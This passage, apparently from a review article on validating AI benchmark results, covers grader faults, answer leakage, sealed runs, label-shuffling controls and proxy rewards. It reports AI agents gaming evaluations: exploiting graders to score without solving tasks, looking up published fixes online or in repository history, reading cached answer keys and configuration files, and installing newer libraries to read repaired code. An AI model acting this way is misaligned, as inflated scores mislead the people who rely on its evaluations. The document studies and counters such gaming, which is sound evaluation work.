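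In three of the seven classes of planted fault, the grader never restored the database, restored it only when no error occurred, or restored it but lost the list of the agent's actions. In the other four, its verdicts depended on the order of grading, or it passed everything, ignored the database or required exact wording. Chen wrote 21 variants of these faults and tried each on three targets: the two parts of tau-bench and a synthetic benchmark of his own. The two parts of tau-bench share grading code, so they are not independent tests.

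This gave 63 combinations. In six of them, Chen's tests could not distinguish the faulty grader from a sound one, which leaves the 57 cases mentioned earlier. The checks missed three of these because the error-handling check, which triggers an error and looks at what the grader does next, returned "not applicable" when the error was hidden. An evaluator should investigate such a result before counting it as a pass.

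Chen's repaired copy of the grader passed all eight checks, including the do-nothing control, even on the airline tasks. This seems to contradict the 38% that Zhu and colleagues found, but Chen probably ran the control only on tasks that require a change to the database, as his description suggests. If so, his checks tested the grading code but excluded the impossible tasks, and an evaluator needs to run the control on those too.

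The method also did not work on a second benchmark. The control with the reference solution requires the correct final state, which that benchmark's software creates only during its own runs. Of the 21 tasks that Chen set aside for testing, three looked usable, but all three were false positives, so he reports no detection rate for this benchmark. Benchmark developers can avoid this problem by giving outside evaluators a way to produce the correct final state for each task.

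### Agents that exploit the grader

A do-nothing agent should always fail SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 bug-fixing tasks, because each task comes with tests that fail until the code changes. An agent can still pass without fixing the bug if it can interfere with the tests. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces BenchJack, a program that directs a coding agent to search a benchmark for ways to score without solving any tasks. Each exploit has to run through the benchmark's official software and use only the information and actions available to a real agent.

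They applied BenchJack to ten benchmarks. Six involve programming or machine learning (SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro, FrontierSWE, MLE-Bench, SkillsBench and Terminal-Bench). The others are OSWorld for desktop computing, WebArena for websites, NetArena for computer networks and AgentBench, which mixes several kinds of task. The exploits reached near-perfect scores on every benchmark except AgentBench, where they scored below 90%. BenchJack reported 219 separate flaws, although many affected only one task and some could not be exploited on their own.

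*How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026) reports that in an earlier round by the same team, the agent scored 100% on five of the eight benchmarks, roughly 100% on a sixth, about 98% on GAIA and 73% on OSWorld. The BenchJack paper, which appeared a month later, reports a score above 90% on OSWorld. The 73% was therefore probably due to the limits of the first exploit, so a low score for an exploit is weak evidence that a grader is secure.

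Repaired benchmarks also need to be checked for new exploits. After one round of patches by a coding agent, the original exploits scored close to zero on almost every benchmark. But when BenchJack searched the patched versions again, it found new exploits, and the share of exploitable tasks had fallen by more than half on only four benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench were still highly exploitable. Wang and colleagues blame designs in which the agent and the grader share an environment, which patches to the code don't change.

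The four that improved were AgentBench, WebArena, OSWorld and SWE-bench Pro. Three rounds of searching and patching brought the exploitable share below 10% on all four, and to 0% on WebArena and OSWorld. A result of 0% means that BenchJack found no further exploit, but a different program or a person might still find one. It also applies only to the patched version, so an evaluator who downloads one of these benchmarks should check which version it is.

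### Checking that correct work passes

The usual positive control is to submit the reference solution, as *Anchor* did. In SWE-bench, however, the tests and the reference solution come from the same code change, so the reference solution can pass the tests even when other correct solutions fail them.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) audits the 138 tasks that the company's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required a particular implementation. For example, one task's tests import a function by a name that the task description never mentions, so a working solution that uses another name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description left out, and the remaining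 5.1% had other problems.

OpenAI chose these tasks because models often failed them, so 59.4% is not the rate for the whole benchmark. The 82 flawed tasks are about 16% of the 500, and the 362 tasks outside the audit may also have flaws. The flaws don't lower every model's score equally, because tests that reject most correct solutions can favour a model that has already seen the expected one. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and its reasoning on one of them included details from the software's release notes.

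A grader can also become too strict after its release. Zhu and colleagues found that 13 of the 46 web-browser tasks in OSWorld no longer worked because the websites had changed, which made the leading open-source agent's score on the web-browser tasks 28 percentage points too low. Faulty tools can cause a similar error. In tau2-bench, one tool is documented as adding data only to active phone lines, but it also accepts suspended ones. Bellibatlu and colleagues found that, on 1,120 test cases built around this defect, the grader rewarded every top-up of a suspended line and failed the repaired tool, which refuses the request. None of the benchmark's reference solutions triggers the defect, so submitting them would not have revealed it.

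To find such errors, an evaluator needs correct solutions that differ from the reference. Chen's alternative spellings serve this purpose for short answers. For code, the evaluator can collect independently written solutions or ask engineers to review the tasks that strong models keep failing, as OpenAI did.

OpenAI's first audit recommended switching to SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark with 731 public tasks. OpenAI withdrew that advice later the same year in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter had flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents supervised by researchers judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of the benchmark), and a separate review with five engineers per task judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken. Both reviews looked only at flagged tasks, so any flaws the filter missed would add to that figure.

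Some of the broken tasks had tests that rejected correct solutions, while others had tests that checked so little that an incomplete fix could pass. The agents found these weak tests in 4.1% of the benchmark's tasks, and the engineers found them in 9.4%. Despite the broken tasks, the best models had reached a pass rate of 80.3%. If 30% of the tasks are broken, at least 10 points of that score came from broken tasks, because the sound ones can account for at most 70. Incomplete fixes probably explain only part of this. The models must also have passed some tasks with unstated requirements, either by guessing the missing details or because they had seen them before.

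## Controls for answer leakage

A model that passes a programming task by remembering the published fix has benefited from answer leakage, even if the leak was unintentional. Training is one of four ways answers can reach a system.

| Route | Example | Control | Result if nothing leaked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | The training data included the published solution | Fresh private tasks | Old and fresh tasks of equal difficulty get equal scores |
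| Task environment | The agent finds the answer key in a cached file | Sealed run | The sealed score matches the open one |
| Internet | The agent looks up the solution during the run | Sealed run; planted wrong answers or unsolvable cases | No planted answer turns up and no unsolvable case passes |
| Data preparation | The labels of the test cases help to choose the model's inputs | Shuffled labels, with the whole pipeline rerun | The score falls to chance |

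These controls can't replace one another. Cutting off the internet doesn't remove what a model memorised in training, and new tasks don't help if someone leaves the answers in the environment. CAISI, the AI evaluation centre at the US standards agency NIST, reported such a case in 2025, in which its agents found the solution in a task's configuration file.

### Answers seen in training

A model can't have memorised solutions that nobody had published when its training ended, so a higher score on old tasks than on fresh ones suggests leakage, provided the two sets are equally hard. One way to check their difficulty is to test an older model whose training ended before either set of answers appeared. If that model also scores ten points lower on the fresh tasks, they are probably harder, and a ten-point drop for a newer model doesn't suggest leakage.

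Few capable models predate the bug fixes in SWE-bench Verified, which are years old. In *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards*, Yang, Qin and colleagues (2026) instead paired each of 199 benchmark tasks with a bug fix from the same code repository that was not in SWE-bench. The paired fixes were similar in size and dated within a year of each other. Two models saw only the repository's name and a description of the bug, and had to name up to three files that the fix changed. A model that did much better on the benchmark tasks might be remembering them, since it had no access to the code.

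About 32% of the benchmark descriptions and 29% of the matched ones gave away the answer by naming a file that the fix changed. Yang and colleagues dropped a pair if either description named such a file, and after one further exclusion they had 100 pairs. GPT-4.1 was right on 71% of the benchmark tasks and 61% of the matched ones, a difference of 10 points with a 95% interval from −3 to 23. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash the difference was 7 points, with an interval from −7 to 21.

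These results are inconclusive, and the design made that likely. GPT-4.1's interval implies a standard error of about 6.6 points, so the comparison would miss a true difference smaller than about 13 points more than half the time. Detecting a 10-point difference 80% of the time would take about 350 pairs.

Even a clear difference would not have proved memorisation, because people selected the tasks in SWE-bench Verified partly for their clear descriptions, which could make them easier than the matched tasks. The matched fixes are also public and older than GPT-4.1's training cutoff, so the model may have memorised some of them, which would shrink the difference. Private matched tasks would prevent that memorisation, but the Verified tasks could still be easier.

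In a further test for memorisation, Yang and colleagues asked the models to reproduce the published fix, and an automatic scorer searched the replies for exact lines from it. The scorer found a match in 3 of 168 replies. Two of the researchers read a sample of the replies and agreed that five reproduced something specific to the fix. The scorer had matched only one of those five, so the team drew no conclusion from the test.

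They also checked nine setups on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard for leaks through training, through searches during the run and through the evaluation software. They could not show that the route was closed in any of the 27 combinations of setup and route, partly because they counted missing evidence as "unknown" rather than "closed". They confirmed leaks in four setups, all through the software around the agent.

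### Sealed runs

In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain reports sealed runs by Cursor, which makes a code editor. Before each run, Cursor's harness deleted the repository's history and kept only the current files, then restored the history for grading. The harness also blocked internet access except to package registries, where programmers download software libraries.

On SWE-bench Pro, sealing lowered Claude Opus 4.8's score at its highest effort setting from 87.1% to 73.0%, a drop of 14.1 points. Composer 2.5's score fell 20.7 points, from 74.7% to 54.0%, while the older Opus 4.6 lost less than 1 point. Jain gives no error margins. If each score covers all 731 public tasks, the standard error of each of the two larger drops is at most about 2.5 points, so chance can't explain them.

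Cursor makes Composer 2.5, so it has little reason to exaggerate how much of the model's score came from looking up answers. It does have some interest in the general conclusion, because it prefers its own private benchmark, CursorBench, to public ones.

The drops were smaller on SWE-bench Multilingual, a related benchmark that covers several programming languages, but they changed the ranking.

| Model | Open run (%) | Sealed run (%) | Drop (points) |
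|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 (max) | 91.16 | 82.03 | 9.1 |
| Composer 2.5 | 79.15 | 71.60 | 7.5 |
| GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | 77.80 | 74.40 | 3.4 |
| Opus 4.6 (max) | 76.33 | 76.06 | 0.3 |

Composer 2.5 scored 2.8 points higher than Opus 4.6 in the open run but 4.5 points lower in the sealed run. Opus 4.8's lead over Opus 4.6 shrank from 14.8 points in the open run to 6.0 in the sealed run, so more than half of the apparent progress between those two versions disappeared.

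### What else sealing changes

Programmers read documentation, and they look through a project's history to find out why the code is the way it is. Cursor's seal removes both, so some of each drop may come from losing legitimate tools. The tiny drop for Opus 4.6 doesn't rule this out, because a model that rarely uses those tools would lose little without them.

Private tasks can separate the effect of losing leaked answers from the effect of losing tools. Their answers aren't available anywhere, so any drop in score on them after sealing must come from losing the tools. For example, if sealing lowers a model's score by 14 points on public tasks and 4 on private ones, the leak accounts for about 10 points. This assumes that both sets of tasks depend equally on the tools.

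An evaluator can also reduce leakage by deleting only the changes made after the bug report and keeping the earlier history. SWE-bench's developers now do this in the environments they distribute, but Cursor was using older copies.

A seal can also be incomplete, which makes the drop in score understate the leakage. CAISI found OpenAI's o3 installing the newest version of a library and reading the repaired code there. Cursor's sealed runs still allowed access to package registries, so an agent could have done the same unless the harness also blocked later versions. Planting a known fix on each route, as described earlier, would test whether the seal blocks that route.

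The size of the drop also depends on the instructions. Jain notes that agents tried to find existing fixes more often when the prompt told them to work without stopping. The 14.1-point drop therefore applies to Opus 4.8 with Cursor's prompts and environment, and another evaluator could measure a different drop for the same model.

### How much do looked-up answers add?

Traces show whether an agent used an available route to the answer. Cursor had an AI auditor read 731 of Opus 4.8's traces on SWE-bench Pro without knowing which runs had passed. The agent found the fix on the public web in 57% of the traces and in the repository's history in 9%. Of the successful runs, 63% had retrieved the fix.

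If all of those successes had depended on the retrieved fix, sealing would have lowered the score by about 55 points (63% of 87.1), but the score fell by only 14.1. Unless the seal leaked badly, Opus 4.8 could have solved about three quarters of those tasks by itself. The share of passes that involve a looked-up answer can therefore be far larger than the amount by which the score is inflated.

*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues, 2026), from the security company Dreadnode, tested 22 models on 23 tasks from Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles in which the agent has to find a secret string. Each model tried each puzzle once under each of three prompts, for 1,518 runs. The agents had a web search tool, and solutions to many of the puzzles are online. An AI judge read every trace, a program searched for suspicious commands that the judge had missed, and a person settled the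 remaining disagreements.

Under the first prompt, which had no rule against looking up solutions, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks but only 26.1% without any sign of cheating. Kouremetis and colleagues attribute the whole 15-point gap to cheating. By their measure, GPT-5.4's score was five times what it should have been, because only 2 of its 10 passes showed no sign of cheating.

In a second prompt, the agents were told to solve the puzzles legitimately and not to search for solutions. GPT-5.4 then passed 11 tasks, 9 of them cleanly, and Opus 4.8 went from 8 clean passes out of 19 to 20 out of 20. Across the 21 models with valid runs under both prompts, passes with signs of cheating fell from 75 to 30, but total passes hardly changed, from 205 to 204. Unless the audit missed many more violations under the second prompt, the models could solve most of these puzzles without help, so the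 26.1% underestimates their ability.

The comparison is more reliable for all the models together than for any one of them. Kouremetis and colleagues estimate that two runs of the same model can differ by about four of the 23 tasks by chance. Prompting is also no substitute for sealing off the answers, since eight models had passes with signs of cheating even under the third prompt, which threatened automatic failure.

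### Why audits report different rates

Published rates of cheating range from under 1% to about two thirds, even for the same benchmark.

| Audit | Runs in the count | What counts as a case | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, Cybench | All runs | Agent solves the task with a solution found online | About 0.3% |
| Kouremetis and colleagues, Cybench, first prompt | All runs | Any attempt to find the solution | 33.0% |
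| Kouremetis and colleagues, Cybench, first prompt | Passes only | A pass with any such attempt | 37.1% |
| Jain, SWE-bench Pro | Passes only | Agent retrieves the fix | 63% |
| Shao and colleagues, SWE-bench Pro | Runs preselected as suspicious | A shortcut that earned credit | 10.8% |
| Shao and colleagues, Frontier Science | Passes only | A shortcut that earned credit | 67.0% |

Kouremetis and colleagues give the CAISI rate, but CAISI itself reports only counts: three Cybench cases with GPT-5, one with o3 and none with the other models it checked. It warns that its search may have missed some cases.

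Part of the hundredfold gap between the two Cybench audits comes from how they count. Kouremetis and colleagues include failed attempts and flag any search that names the puzzle or its competition, even if it finds nothing useful. Counting only passes with signs of cheating, as a share of all runs, lowers their rate from 33.0% to 15.4%. They also gave their agents a dedicated search tool and used mostly newer models, while CAISI's agents went online through general programming tools. Running one detector over both sets of traces would show how much of the remaining gap comes from the agents.

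The two results for SWE-bench Pro are harder to reconcile, because Opus 4.8 probably produced both sets of traces. Shao and colleagues found 14 cases among 130 runs they had already picked out as suspicious, a sixth of Jain's rate. The gap may come from a difference in internet access, since most of the fixes in Jain's audit came from the public web. It is less likely to come from Shao and colleagues' detector, HackDetect, which counts only shortcuts that earned credit, because a retrieved fix that passes should count.

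HackDetect also misses cases. Shao and colleagues applied it to 2,385 traces from 15 benchmarks, and the share it flagged ranged from 67.0% on Frontier Science to zero on five sets of traces. They then labelled 53 of the Frontier Science traces by hand and found that 38 copied from the source paper. HackDetect had flagged 29 of those 38, plus two that did not copy. If those 53 traces are typical, 67.0% is too low. As a negative control, the team also tested HackDetect on runs in which an agent read a hidden file but did not use it, and it correctly flagged none of them.

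### Planted answers and unsolvable cases

An evaluator can detect copying by putting a wrong answer where a leaked one might be, much as mapmakers sometimes add a street that doesn't exist so that they can recognise copies of their map. An agent that copies will give the planted answer, which an agent that works out the solution has no reason to give. If the evaluator puts a different wrong answer in each place, the agent's answer also shows where it was copied from.

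The planted answer must be one that honest mistakes rarely produce. For example, if an honest agent gives the planted number by accident once in 1,000 numerical tasks, the evaluator should expect 0.2 accidental matches in a set of 200. The chance of three or more is about 0.1%, so three matches would be a reasonable threshold.

Planting wrong answers works poorly as a control if the agent can check its answers. A coding agent that finds a planted fix can run it, see that it fails and write its own. The evaluator would then find no match with the planted fix, even though the agent had found and tried it. Planted answers are more informative when the agent can't easily check them, as with the result of an unpublished experiment.

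An unsolvable case avoids this problem. The answer key contains a value that nothing in the task determines, such as a random six-digit number, so the agent has nothing to check a leaked answer against. A blind guess succeeds once in a million attempts, and a pass almost certainly means that the answer came from the key. (The impossible tasks in the next section are different, because an agent can pass them only by breaking the task's rules.)

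*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes unsolvable cases of this kind, which Wahi calls canaries, in a system that automatically rewrites the prompts of AI agents that mostly review contracts. A perfect score on a test set with canaries is evidence of cheating. Wahi had seen agents reach a 100% pass rate by reading cached answer keys when their true rate was 68%. The paper is a field report on his own system. Each test set had 9 to 100 cases and each score came from one run, so the 68% is a rough figure.

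Using more unsolvable cases makes it possible to detect rarer leaks. If an agent copies the answer on a random 10% of tasks, 20 unsolvable cases have an 88% chance of exposing it. Agents may be more likely to look for an answer when they are stuck. That would make the control more sensitive, but the pass rate on unsolvable cases would then overstate how often the agent copies on ordinary tasks.

### Shuffling the labels

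Leaks in data preparation mostly affect systems that learn from labelled examples, such as a program that predicts disease from blood tests. Evaluators often test these systems by cross-validation, in which they divide the cases into, say, ten parts, train on nine, test on the tenth, and repeat until every part has served as the test. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026) state in *Model validation in machine learning* that the result is fair only if every step that depends on the data excludes the test cases. People often break this rule by choosing the model's inputs before they divide the data.

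An invented example shows how much this can matter. A dataset has 60 cases, 30 sick and 30 healthy, and 10,000 measurements per case that are all random noise, so no model can do better than 50% on new cases. The leaky pipeline first picks the ten measurements that correlate most strongly with the labels across all 60 cases. It then cross-validates a simple model that adds up those ten, reversing the sign of any that are lower in sick people.

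The correlation between random noise and the labels has a standard deviation of about 0.13 with 60 cases, but the best ten of 10,000 reach about 0.44 by luck. The test cases helped to select these ten, so the lucky pattern holds for them too. If each measurement has a standard deviation of 1, the sum for a test case leans towards the correct side by 10 × 0.44 = 4.4, with a spread of

√(10 × (1 − 0.44²)) ≈ 2.8

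The average case therefore falls about 1.55 standard deviations on the correct side of the decision boundary, which gives an accuracy of about 94%. The clean pipeline picks its ten measurements again in each round, using only the training cases. Chance patterns in those cases don't carry over to the test cases, so the accuracy averages 50%.

Nobody knows in advance whether the measurements in real data are useless. The evaluator therefore makes them useless by shuffling the labels among the cases, which breaks any real link between measurements and disease, and then reruns the whole pipeline.

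| When the labels are shuffled | Leaky pipeline | Clean pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Before any step that uses them | About 94% | About 50% |
| After the leaky pipeline has chosen its measurements | About 50% | Does not apply |
| After the predictions are fixed | About 50% | About 50% |

Only the first version exposes the leak. In the second, the pipeline chose its measurements to fit the original labels, so they don't predict the shuffled ones, and the leaky pipeline passes the control.

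A single shuffle is not enough with so few cases. The clean pipeline's score would vary by about 6.5 points from one shuffle to the next, so a shuffled score of 60% would be unremarkable. An evaluator might run 99 shuffles and see where the original score ranks among the shuffled scores. If it beats all 99, the p-value is 1/100. In the leaky pipeline, the original 94% would rank somewhere in the middle, so it would be no evidence of ability.

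An evaluator who finds a leak has to repair the pipeline and run it again. If a leaky pipeline gets 97% on real data and 94% on shuffled labels, the model's true advantage isn't the 3-point difference, because the effects of real and chance patterns on the score don't simply add up.

The shuffle also has to give the same label to all recordings from one person. Baygin and colleagues give the example of 600 brain recordings from 30 people. If one person's recordings appear in both the training and the test data, a model can score well by recognising the person. Shuffling all 600 labels separately would hide this, because one person's recordings would then have conflicting labels. The evaluator should instead shuffle the labels among the 30 people, so that each person's recordings share one label. A model that recognises people will then score far above chance.

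### A shuffle that cannot detect leakage

In *GATE AI*, Goehausen and Sousa (2026) tested a program that detects attacks on language models, such as malicious instructions hidden in an email. One check shuffles the labels after the detector has made its predictions, then scores those predictions against the shuffled labels. They argue that a score notably above chance would show that the detector had recognised individual test cases.

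The check can't reveal this, because shuffled labels are unrelated to the predictions no matter how the detector made them. Let *p* be the share of cases with the label "attack" and *q* the share that the detector flags. After shuffling, precision averages *p* and recall averages *q*, so F1 comes to about

2*pq* / (*p* + *q*)

A detector that had copied the entire answer key would score 100% against the original labels. Against shuffled labels, it would score the same on average as a detector that flagged equally many cases without seeing the key, so it would pass the check. Both would have an average AUC of 0.5. The check can still find a bug in the scoring code, such as code that keeps using the original labels after the shuffle.

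Goehausen and Sousa report an F1 of 84.44% on the shuffled labels. A detector can get the same high score by flagging every case, like the constant "unsafe" answer on R-Judge. With *q* = 1, the formula gives 84.44% when about 73% of the cases are attacks.

The 84.44% figure is still odd. The detector's F1 was above 98% with the real labels, so it must flag about as many cases as there are attacks. With *p* and *q* both near 0.73, the formula gives about 73%. Goehausen and Sousa say that *q* was unavailable and describe 84.44% as the upper bound for chance. Their code may have set a new threshold for the shuffled labels, since flagging every case gives the best F1 when the labels are random.

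The shuffled AUC of 0.5146 is also slightly high. If the shuffle covered all 12,111 cases, this AUC is about 2.5 standard errors above 0.5, which happens by chance in roughly 1 in 75 shuffles. Repeating the shuffle would show whether the result was due to chance or a bug.

The same software can retrain the detector from scratch on shuffled labels. This would be a real control for some leaks, but the routine check omits it. A separate check keeps near-identical prompts together when splitting the data and measures how far the score falls. Unlike the shuffle, this check can reveal when a detector is recognising prompts it saw in training.

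### Inputs that reveal the outcome

Even a full rerun with shuffled labels misses leaks from inputs that would not be available when the model makes its prediction. For example, a model meant to predict on a patient's arrival at hospital whether they will die there may be given the length of their stay, which nobody knows yet. Shuffling breaks the link between length of stay and death, so the score falls to chance and the pipeline appears free of leaks. The evaluator has to remove such inputs and train the model again.

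*LeakBench* records when each input becomes available, removes those that come too late and refits the same pipeline. Its main measure is AUPRC, which reflects how many of the patients flagged by the model really die. On synthetic hospital data, removing the late inputs lowered AUPRC from about 0.45 to 0.27. The developers built in most of that drop, because they set the strength of the late inputs to match an earlier study in which such inputs raised AUPRC from 0.24 to 0.44.

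The result on MIMIC-IV, a set of real records from about 430,000 hospital admissions, is better evidence. The late inputs raised AUPRC by 0.38 but AUC by only 0.07. About 2% of these patients died, and when deaths are this rare, a model can rank most survivors correctly and still raise many false alarms for each death it predicts, which lowers AUPRC much more than AUC. An evaluator who looked only at AUC would have thought the leak was minor.

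Removing late inputs by name is unreliable. In one test, a list of forbidden names caught the leak in all ten runs, but in none of them after the developers renamed the columns. Tracing each input back to its source data caught the leak in all ten runs, both before and after the renaming. This method treats an input of unknown origin as a leak, but it does not detect a false statement of origin. The developers decided which inputs come too late, and no independent clinicians have checked those decisions.

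Agents that build such models often choose the late inputs. GPT-6 Astra and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash used them in all ten runs when the instructions didn't specify when the prediction had to be made. When the instructions did specify this, neither agent used them in ten runs, although with so few runs the true rate could still be as high as 31%. The late inputs were also chosen by a simple program that has no language model and keeps adding whichever input most improves the score.

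## Controls for proxy reward

A benchmark can keep its answers completely secret and still give inflated scores if its grader measures a stand-in for the goal. Suppose a programming task asks for a function that returns the median of a list of numbers, and an AI system writes this:

```python
def median(values):
    return sorted(values)[len(values) // 2]
```

The benchmark tests the function on the lists [5], [3, 1, 2] and [9, 7, 8, 1, 2]. The function passes all three because each list has an odd number of values. A stronger test with the list [1, 2, 3, 4] exposes the mistake, because the function returns 3 when the median is 2.5.

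A grader that accepts such a function is weak, but how much it inflates the score depends on how strongly the system has been optimised against it. Suppose 10% of a model's programs are correct and another 5% are wrong but pass the tests. With one attempt per task, the model scores 15%, which is 5 points too high. If the system instead writes up to 20 programs per task and submits the first one that passes, and the attempts are independent, it finds a passing program for 96% of the tasks. A third of those programs are wrong, so the true success rate is 64% and the score is 32 points too high.

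Training can have the same effect without extra attempts at test time. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model writes several answers to each question, software checks them, and training makes the rewarded answers more likely. If correct programs and wrongly accepted ones become more common by the same factor, a third of the passes are still wrong. If wrongly accepted programs are easier to produce, their share of the passes can grow.

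Four controls help to separate the proxy from the goal.

| Control | Null expectation |
|---|---|
| Train a copy of the model with random rewards | The score rises only as much as the training procedure raises it without any information about correct answers |
| Rescore with a stricter metric that the optimisation never used | The optimised system loses no more from the change of metric than the original system |
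| Make the tasks impossible | No system passes |
| Compare two outputs with equal real progress | Both get the same score |

### Training with random rewards

*Spurious Rewards* (Shao et al., 2025) found that training with random rewards can improve a model's accuracy. The null expectation was no improvement, because random rewards contain no information about which answers are right. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable reward checks, reports that in that study random rewards raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, by 21.4 points. Correct rewards raised it by 29.1 points, so the gain from random rewards was nearly three quarters as large.

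The effect depended on the model and the test. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse when trained with random rewards. The gains mostly disappeared on AIME 2025, a newer mathematics competition.

Researchers still disagree about the cause. Rulin Shao and colleagues conjecture that it is clipping, which limits how far one update can change the probability of a piece of text, and that this limit favours whatever the model already tends to do. Qwen2.5-Math already tended to reason in computer code.

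Another explanation is contamination. When researchers gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it reconstructed the rest in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On an uncontaminated benchmark, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) likewise argues that random, format-only or wrong rewards make Qwen2.5 rely less on reasoning and more on memorised answers.

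*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) compares training under random rewards to a change in entropy (how varied the model's outputs are). The paper also argues that its training problems were uncontaminated because none of the datasets appear among the listed sources for Qwen2.5-Math. This is weak evidence against contamination, because the list can be incomplete and the model could have memorised the test problems even if the training problems were new to it.

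Another explanation is that stronger models write fewer wrong answers, so a random reward reinforces fewer of them. *Checking the Checkers* treats the question as open because the studies used different prompts, clipping rules and models.

Contamination can't explain all gains from random rewards. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) found such gains on newly generated arithmetic problems. They took two versions of the same OLMo-2 model, one from the end of general training and one from slightly later, after a stage with more task-focused data had begun. Each version wrote a set of answers, and the team trained both versions on both sets with identical random rewards, repeating each combination 16 times.

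| Answers written by | Version trained | Accuracy before (%) | Mean gain (points) | Accuracy in the best run (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier version | Earlier | 2.5 | 0.6 | 9.5 |
| Earlier version | Later | 13.5 | 4.5 | 80.0 |
| Later version | Earlier | 2.5 | 2.9 | 14.0 |
| Later version | Later | 13.5 | 13.7 | 57.0 |

The later version gained more from the same answers and rewards, so the quality of the answers can't be the whole explanation either. The results also varied widely between runs. In the second row, one run reached 80% although the average gain was only 4.5 points. A single random-reward run could therefore mislead an evaluator, and the average over many runs is a better null expectation. Choosing the run with the best test accuracy doesn't help, because it brings back the information about correct answers that the control was supposed to remove.

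Random rewards also leave the prompt in place, and the model can get a good deal of information about the task from it. Mao and colleagues replaced the arithmetic questions with random text but kept the instruction to solve a maths problem, show the reasoning and give a final number. Accuracy on real problems still rose from 20.5% to 68.5% in the best of 32 runs. When they removed the instruction too, accuracy stayed between 14.5% and 23% at every check. To measure how much the correct rewards contributed, an evaluator should therefore keep the starting model, prompts and number of updates the same in both arms. A control closer to zero also requires removing the instruction.

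A gain under random rewards undermines the claim that the model improved by learning which answers were right. The improvement may still be real, since the model may solve more problems after training. The *Spurious Rewards* results suggest repeating the comparison on fresh problems and with a second model family to show how far the gain depends on one model's earlier training.

### Rescoring with a stricter metric

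The simplest way to use a stricter metric is to run the stronger test and see which passes disappear, as in the median function example. To find out whether optimisation made the problem worse, the evaluator must also apply both metrics to the system from before optimisation. If the original model loses 5 points under the stricter tests and the trained one loses 15, training has probably increased the share of wrongly accepted work. If both lose 5 points, the grader is weak, but there is no sign that the model learned to exploit it during training.

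*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) reports a more direct, preregistered comparison. It used MBPP, a set of short Python tasks with about three tests each, and MBPP+, which adds about 105 automatically generated tests per task. Zhang trained copies of a small coding model, Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, on the same 250 tasks for 400 steps, rewarding one arm for passing the original tests and the other for passing the extra ones. The arms were otherwise identical, and each had five runs with different random seeds. Zhang then repeated the design with small DeepSeek and Llama models.

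With the Qwen model, the arm with the weak tests received 8.37 points more reward during training than the stricter arm. On 292 held-out tasks scored with the extra tests, it finished 0.20 points behind, with a 90% interval from 0.74 points behind to 0.42 ahead. That interval is within the preregistered 1.5-point margin for a harmless difference. The stricter arm had trained on the same kind of tests, which if anything should have favoured it, so the small gap is fairly convincing.

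Both arms scored about 2 to 3 points higher than the original model on the held-out MBPP tasks, so the models learned something from training, but the extra reward didn't indicate extra ability.

The model doesn't seem to have learned to cheat from the weak tests. Programs that passed the original tests but failed the extra ones made up 14.5% of the rewarded programs in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last. Untrained models already produced most of the same wrong outputs. In a later experiment with twice as many steps, Zhang again found no increase in the share of rewarded programs that failed the extra tests, but would probably have missed a rise of about four points in the Llama runs.

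Zhang could predict where false passes would occur by drawing 16 programs per task from the untrained model and running both sets of tests on them. The ranking of tasks from this check had a correlation of 0.80 with the ranking during training. On the tasks it flagged, 45.9% of the rewarded programs were false passes, compared with 2.1% on the others. An evaluator can use this check as a control before any training.

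The stricter metric needs checking too. Zhang audited all 2,821 false passes from the Qwen runs and confirmed a real bug in only 47.57%. The others included correct programs that faulty extra tests rejected, cases where the test input broke the task's rules, and programs that ran out of time. The 8.37 points therefore probably overstate how much reward went to wrong code. The confirmed share was 68.84% under the first version of the audit rules and fell as Zhang found more faults in the tests. About 1.4% of the programs that passed the stricter tests failed the original ones, which the stricter set did not include.

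Zhang notes that the experiment covers only models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, short tasks and one family of benchmarks, so it doesn't rule out a problem in larger models or with longer training. With five runs per arm, it could not reliably detect a true difference of 0.2 to 1.5 points, so it doesn't show that the two arms were equally good. The Qwen arm with the weak tests also did 1.60 points worse on held-out tasks whose original tests were weak. But Zhang made that comparison after seeing the data, five tasks account for most of the difference, and in the DeepSeek runs the difference was in the opposite direction.

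A stricter metric can also count something the original ignored, such as wrong answers. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compared Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct with a reasoning model of the same size, trained with reinforcement learning, on factual questions. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct left 2,492 questions unanswered, while the reasoning model left only 63. On the questions both attempted, their accuracy was almost the same, at 17.4% and 17.1%. A benchmark that counts correct answers and ignores wrong ones would reward the extra guessing. Reinforcement learning probably didn't cause the difference, since a model trained only on examples of reasoning left just 76 unanswered. The paper also found that some reported gains shrink when both models get the same number of samples, which controls for repeated attempts.

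### When a faulty reward does damage

Zhang's stricter tests had errors of their own, as most real metrics do. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by using a task whose true reward a program can compute exactly. In the task, rules allow or block an AI agent's action based on ten features, such as the tool and the user's role. The model has to explain the decision by naming the features that caused it. The features have 124,416 possible combinations, few enough for a program to find every minimal set of features that settles a decision. The true reward, which has a maximum of 1, is high when the model names the features that matter and leaves out the rest.

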